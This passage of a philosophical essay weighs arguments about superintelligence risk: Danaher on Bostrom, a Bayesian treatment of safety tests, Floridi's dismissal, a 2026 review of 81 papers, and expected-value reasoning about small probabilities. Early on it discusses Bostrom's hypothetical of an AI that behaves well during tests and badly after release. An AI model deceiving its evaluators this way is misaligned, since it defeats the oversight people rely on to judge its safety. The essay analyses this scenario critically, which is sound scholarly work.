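He draws a comparison with an argument about God and suffering. Some suffering seems to serve no good purpose, such as that of a deer dying slowly in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. Many atheists infer that it probably serves none, and that a good and all-powerful God therefore probably doesn't exist. *Sceptical theists* reject this inference. They say human understanding is so limited that God could have reasons we know nothing about.

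Danaher finds the same pattern in Bostrom's work. Critics of Bostrom propose testing an AI in a controlled environment and releasing it only if it behaves well. Bostrom answers that a superintelligence could behave well during the tests and badly afterwards. In both debates, one side blocks an ordinary inference from how things seem to how they are by appealing to a mind far greater than ours.

Danaher draws two conclusions from this, and they conflict. One is that Bostrom's idea is absurd:

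1. If an idea commits us to absurd beliefs, we should abandon or revise it.
2. The idea that no amount of good behaviour is evidence of safety commits us to absurd beliefs.
3. Therefore we should abandon or revise it.

To support the second premise, Danaher says engineers have relied successfully on this kind of evidence for as long as they have built AI systems. He also compares Bostrom's idea with David Hume's point that past sunrises don't prove the sun will rise tomorrow. Hume was right, but people still plan for tomorrow. Danaher says the comparison reveals an "absurdly low modal standard" in the debate, meaning that outlandish scenarios count for a great deal merely because they are possible.

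The other conclusion is that the low standard may be correct, because we have no idea how a superintelligence would think. In that case, Bostrom isn't worried enough, and people should stop all AI research now and hope that no existing system is dangerous. Danaher doesn't choose between the two conclusions.

I don't think we have to accept either of them, because evidence can count for something without being conclusive. Suppose that before any tests we have a credence of 0.2 that a system is dangerous, and that safe systems always pass. If dangerous systems pass half the time, then after a pass our credence should be

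(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.1 / 0.9

or about 0.11. If dangerous systems always pass, it should stay at 0.2. So the mere possibility that a dangerous system could pass doesn't make the tests worthless. What matters is how often that would happen. In the worst case, passing tells us nothing, and we should be exactly as worried as we were before the tests.

Danaher accepts in a footnote that probabilities matter. He says a risk of 0.05 or 0.1 may justify action when the stakes are this high, but an infinitesimal one does not.

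### "Not logically impossible" but "utterly implausible"

In 2015, the philosopher of information Luciano Floridi had no doubt that the risk from superintelligence was too small to worry about. *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L.* grants that a superintelligence could develop, but calls this "a mere logical possibility". There is also no contradiction in supposing that a relative you have never heard of has just died and left you $10 million. Floridi contrasts "I could be sick tomorrow", said by someone who already feels unwell, with "I could be a butterfly that dreams to be a human being."

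He concluded that true AI, of the kind seen in films, is "not logically impossible but it is utterly implausible". He argued that nobody had any idea how to begin to engineer it, partly because people understand so little about their own brains. He also promised to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal for passing the Turing test in the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, before 16 July 2018, but none did.

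He repeated the verdict in *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016). His example of the state of AI was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was denying the Holocaust within hours. Microsoft withdrew it after 16 hours. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, the same month Tay appeared.

Floridi's reason has held up much worse than his bet. Engineers still don't fully understand the brain, but they found they could train a large network without that understanding. Their systems have since proved conjectures that specialists had failed to prove for decades. Anyone who judged in 2015 that such machines were utterly implausible was shown to be wrong within about ten years.

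Floridi could reply that these machines aren't true AI because they still don't understand anything. In the same essay he says that digital technologies "outperform us in ever more tasks, despite being no cleverer than a toaster", and that they are better than us only in the way a dishwasher is better at washing dishes. That reply defends his verdict on true AI but undermines his inference from it that any concern about superintelligence is "laughable". If machines can outperform us without being clever, then a machine could outperform us in virtually all domains, and so be a superintelligence in the sense of performance, without being clever. Its lack of understanding would not make any harm it did less serious. Floridi's argument therefore also changes the meaning of "AI", from machines that truly think to machines that are very good at tasks.

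He is still right that, in general, the absence of a contradiction is a very poor reason to expect something. He also warns against extrapolating growth, one of Thorstad's themes. He quotes a joke from *The Economist* that the average turkey grew from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to over 30 pounds, so at this rate turkeys will be as big as people in 150 years.

### A review of 81 papers

In *AI going rogue?* (2026), Bareis, Ackerl and Heil looked for the assumptions behind academic work on existential risk from AI. On 27 September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for papers that mentioned AI together with terms such as "existential risk" or "human extinction". They found 233 records, and 81 remained after they removed duplicates and papers that barely discussed the subject. At least two of the three researchers read each remaining paper.

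Bareis and colleagues found that many of the papers rest on assumptions that nobody argues for. Some define dangerous AI as conscious or self-aware and assume that machines will become so. Many move from existing AI to AGI without explaining what AGI is or how it would be achieved. Almost none discuss the chips, electricity, investment and political support that such a machine would need. Bareis and colleagues also criticise the widespread use of numerical probabilities, which they think makes guesses look objective. They conclude that existential risks from AI are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible futures that policymakers should treat as a priority.

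Several of these criticisms are fair, and the one about numbers also applies to Anna, Ben and Clara. Their credences are invented to show how a calculation works, which is not a reason to adopt them. But an unsupported assumption can be true. If a paper assumes without argument that machines will become conscious, someone else may still make a better case for it. The worry doesn't depend on consciousness anyway, since a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense could lack it.

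The choice of databases also affects the result. The review covers only papers in indexed academic journals and proceedings, and acknowledges that critics seem to publish elsewhere. The better arguments on the other side may also appear elsewhere, because much of the work on AI risk is in books, blog posts and reports. The search took place in September 2024, before most of the recent advances in mathematics and software, so the papers it found could not have cited most of them as evidence.

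### Small probabilities of great harm

People who worry about AI often reply to such criticism that the probability doesn't have to be high to justify concern. Goertzel reports that in Bostrom's view even a 1 per cent chance that human-level AI is near would deserve careful attention. Most homeowners insure against fire for the same reason, although very few of their houses will burn down.

The reply works for some probabilities and not for others. Suppose that a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, and that some precaution would reduce its probability by a tenth. If the probability is 1 per cent, the precaution saves

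0.01 × 0.1 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000

lives on average, which would justify an enormous expense. If the probability is 10^(−12), it saves less than a thousandth of a life on average, and the money would do more good almost anywhere else. Superintelligence is possible in both cases, so its possibility alone can't tell us whether to pay for the precaution.

Some people try to avoid the question of probability by treating the stakes as infinite. Any chance above zero would then outweigh every ordinary concern, as in Pascal's wager, where even a tiny chance of eternal happiness is supposed to justify believing in God. Häggström insists that he isn't arguing this way. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years at roughly 10 per cent, and a risk that large is worth reducing even if the stakes are finite.

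Pascal's reasoning would also support opposite policies. Goertzel points out that advanced AI might protect humanity from other dangers, such as nanotechnology and synthetic biology. So either building superintelligence or failing to build it could destroy us. If any possibility of extinction were a decisive reason to act, we would have decisive reasons both to build it and not to. The two sides therefore have to compare probabilities. For example, if a ten-year delay lowered the risk from AI by one percentage point but raised the risk from engineered diseases by two, it would make extinction more likely. Believers and atheists similarly need some further reason to prefer one starting premise of the modal ontological argument to the other.

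Attention and money spent on one danger can't also be spent on others. Bareis and colleagues worry that talk of extinction distracts politicians from harms that AI already causes, and Floridi lists famine, poverty and environmental disasters among the problems it pushes aside. This is a good reason to ask how likely a catastrophe is and how much any given precaution would help, but not to ignore every danger that hasn't happened yet, since waiting may make it too late to prevent the harm.
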